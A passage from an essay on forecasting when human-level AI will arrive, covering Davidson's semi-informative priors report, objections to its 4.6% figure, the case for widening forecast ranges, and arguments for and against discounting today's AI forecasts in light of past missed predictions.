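| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The research figures are higher because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson estimated that growth from the number of published papers, which had risen by about 11% a year, while the overall US research workforce had long grown by about 4% a year.

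The compute figures depend on how much companies will spend. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. With his central settings, these assumptions gave 7% and 13% before he accounted for comparisons with the brain and evolution. Today's largest runs already cost about $500 million, so spending passed his cautious figure ten years early. Anyone who accepts the method should now lean towards the higher results.

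The last column of the table applies a version of the argument that early researchers lacked the machines they needed. Computing power comparable to the brain's had become affordable by around 2000, so someone might reasonably ignore all failures before then. Starting even later, in 2012, leaves only 14 failed years, and Laplace's rule then gives 40% for the next ten years instead of 12%. But with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the old failures barely lower the forecast, so the later start raises it only from 2.6% to 3.1%.

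A sceptic can also start the count much earlier, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. Starting in 5000 BC and counting every year equally would make the probability tiny. Davidson thought this unfair because technology advanced slowly in ancient times. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With a starting probability of 1 in 300, including them lowered his calendar-year estimate only from 4.2% to about 3%.

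Davidson combined the three ways of counting, allowed a 10% chance that such AI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance that it would arrive by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He also calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6% if such AI had not arrived by the end of 2025, as turned out to be the case.

### Objections to the 4.6%

In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum post that introduces Davidson's work, a reader argued that Davidson counted the failures twice. In the reader's view, we know AI is "highly ambitious" only because nobody has managed to build it, so the failures had already lowered the first-year chance before Davidson lowered it again for each failed year. The reader preferred Laplace's rule, which gave about 10% by 2036 even if AI could be ruled out until 2028. The reader added that the choice between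 days and years hardly matters after so many decades.

Davidson replied that the label would have been fair in 1956, since the goal was to automate nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing about the failure may have influenced his range, which would make it too conservative. His defence seems mostly right, because even his optimistic reference class gives 1 in 50, far below Laplace's 1 in 2.

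Another objection is that human-level AI requires many abilities, so it isn't one discovery with a constant yearly chance. In Davidson's tests, accounting for this raised the probability slightly. If AI requires several separate achievements, success in the first few decades was very unlikely, so those decades of failure should lower the forecast less. When he kept the chance of success within the first century the same, requiring two achievements raised the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%. These tests assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. Evidence that dozens are missing would be a good argument for a lower figure.

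Davidson deliberately kept his isolated forecaster from learning what AI can do, and this is the most serious limitation. In 2021 he warned that the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were plainly far from general intelligence. In late 2026, AI proves famous conjectures and completes day-long software tasks, so the omission more likely makes those probabilities too low.

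The 4.6% is therefore a prior, to be updated on what AI can do now. It corresponds to odds of about 1 to 21. If a reader thinks today's systems are three times as likely to exist in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 3 to 21, a probability of about 13%. If the reader thinks they are ten times as likely, the probability is about 33%. The factors of three and ten are illustrations, but people disagree that much about current AI, and their disagreement changes the forecast more than whether the first-year chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in 300.

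Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that updating works well if the true explanation is among those the forecaster is considering, but that in AI it may not be. Sempere notes that the researchers at MIRI had thought about advanced AI for years and still failed to foresee the rise of language models.

### Widening in both directions

If we may not have the right explanation for the old failures, it makes more sense to widen the range of forecast dates than to shift them by a precise amount. Armstrong and Sotala likewise thought their collection of predictions gave strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline, but they did not recommend moving every date later.

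Suppose a forecaster expects human-level AI in 10 years and is 80% sure that it will take between 5 and 20. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, there is about a 1% chance of AI within 3 years and a 2% chance that it takes more than 30. If the forecaster halves the lower limit and doubles the upper one, the 80% range becomes 2.5 to 40 years. The chance of AI within 3 years then rises to 13%, and the chance that it takes more than 30 rises to 15%.

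Widening the range of a forecast raises a sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI arrives in the next few years, but lowers the estimate of someone already confident that it is very near. A forecaster who expects AI in two years, and is 90% sure of it within three, would drop to about 65% after widening the range to the same degree.

The recent surprises on benchmarks and in mathematics were mostly results that came sooner than forecast, so a forecaster who extends only the late end of the range has to explain why they don't count. Extending only that end would be reasonable if the only evidence were the old forecasts of human-level AI, which all gave dates that were too early.

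### Why today's forecasts may deserve a discount

Gary Marcus and the Prospect essay both cite the missed dates as a reason not to trust current predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala thought recent predictions probably shared the old errors. Identifying a mistake that today's forecasters may be repeating can be a good argument for discounting their predictions, even without a count of past failures.

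Today's forecasters may be repeating the first-step fallacy, since they rely heavily on software and mathematics, as the founders relied on chess and logic. They may also be underestimating what they don't know. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the earliest researchers realised that they didn't understand how people think, but most expected to work it out within a few years.

A reader can calculate a discount on these grounds. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2031, and the reader sees a 40% chance that some unlisted obstacle would delay it beyond that year. If the forecaster hasn't allowed for such obstacles, the reader should multiply 50% by 0.6, which gives 30%. If the forecaster has, a further discount would count the obstacles twice.

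The comparison with chess is weaker than it was, but it still applies to work that computers can't easily score. Sempere's point about missing explanations is also a reason to discount today's forecasts somewhat, although the rise of language models shows that forecasters can overlook shortcuts as well as obstacles.

### Why they may not

In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He was dismayed that so many attendees were worried about AI, and criticised this in an article for Vox. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

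He identifies two rules of thumb that misled him. One was that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had believed, or had little reason to try. The other was to distrust any argument that required several imaginative leaps.

Matthews also says that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, and erred mostly by underestimating how much companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which many people thought extravagant. Matthews expected the actual figure to be $650 billion to $700 billion.

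Matthews now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funded much of this community and published Davidson's report. He also chose his examples knowing who had succeeded, though he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose similar speculation went badly wrong. The people he met in 2015 were right that AI would become very important, but that is different from being right about when it would match people at everything. Matthews accepts this distinction. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he no longer dismisses them outright.

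Sceptics' records need the same scrutiny. Sempere points out that predicting no change works well until a change happens. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, the average wait for one is about 50 years. Until then, people who said 0% will have a better record than those who correctly said 2%. Someone who has said every year since 1956 that human-level AI won't arrive in the next twelve months has been right 70 times, and would have been right just as often if it were due in 2027.

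Good scores in studies of long-range forecasting are less reassuring if the events being forecast were rare. Sempere cites research in which experts' forecasts of slow political changes, 25 years ahead, had a Brier score of 0.07. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If only 7% of the possible changes took place, someone who gave each a probability of zero would also score 0.07.

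A fairer discount would depend on the individual forecaster. Sempere quotes a review by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that futurists who applied one big idea to everything, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, did badly, while those who knew a subject deeply and learned from their mistakes did better. The poor predictors seldom examined their errors seriously and often used a few lucky successes to promote their next predictions. By that standard, Kurzweil's generous scoring of his own book is a reason to discount his forecasts more, and Todd's account of the forecasts he got wrong is a reason to discount his less.
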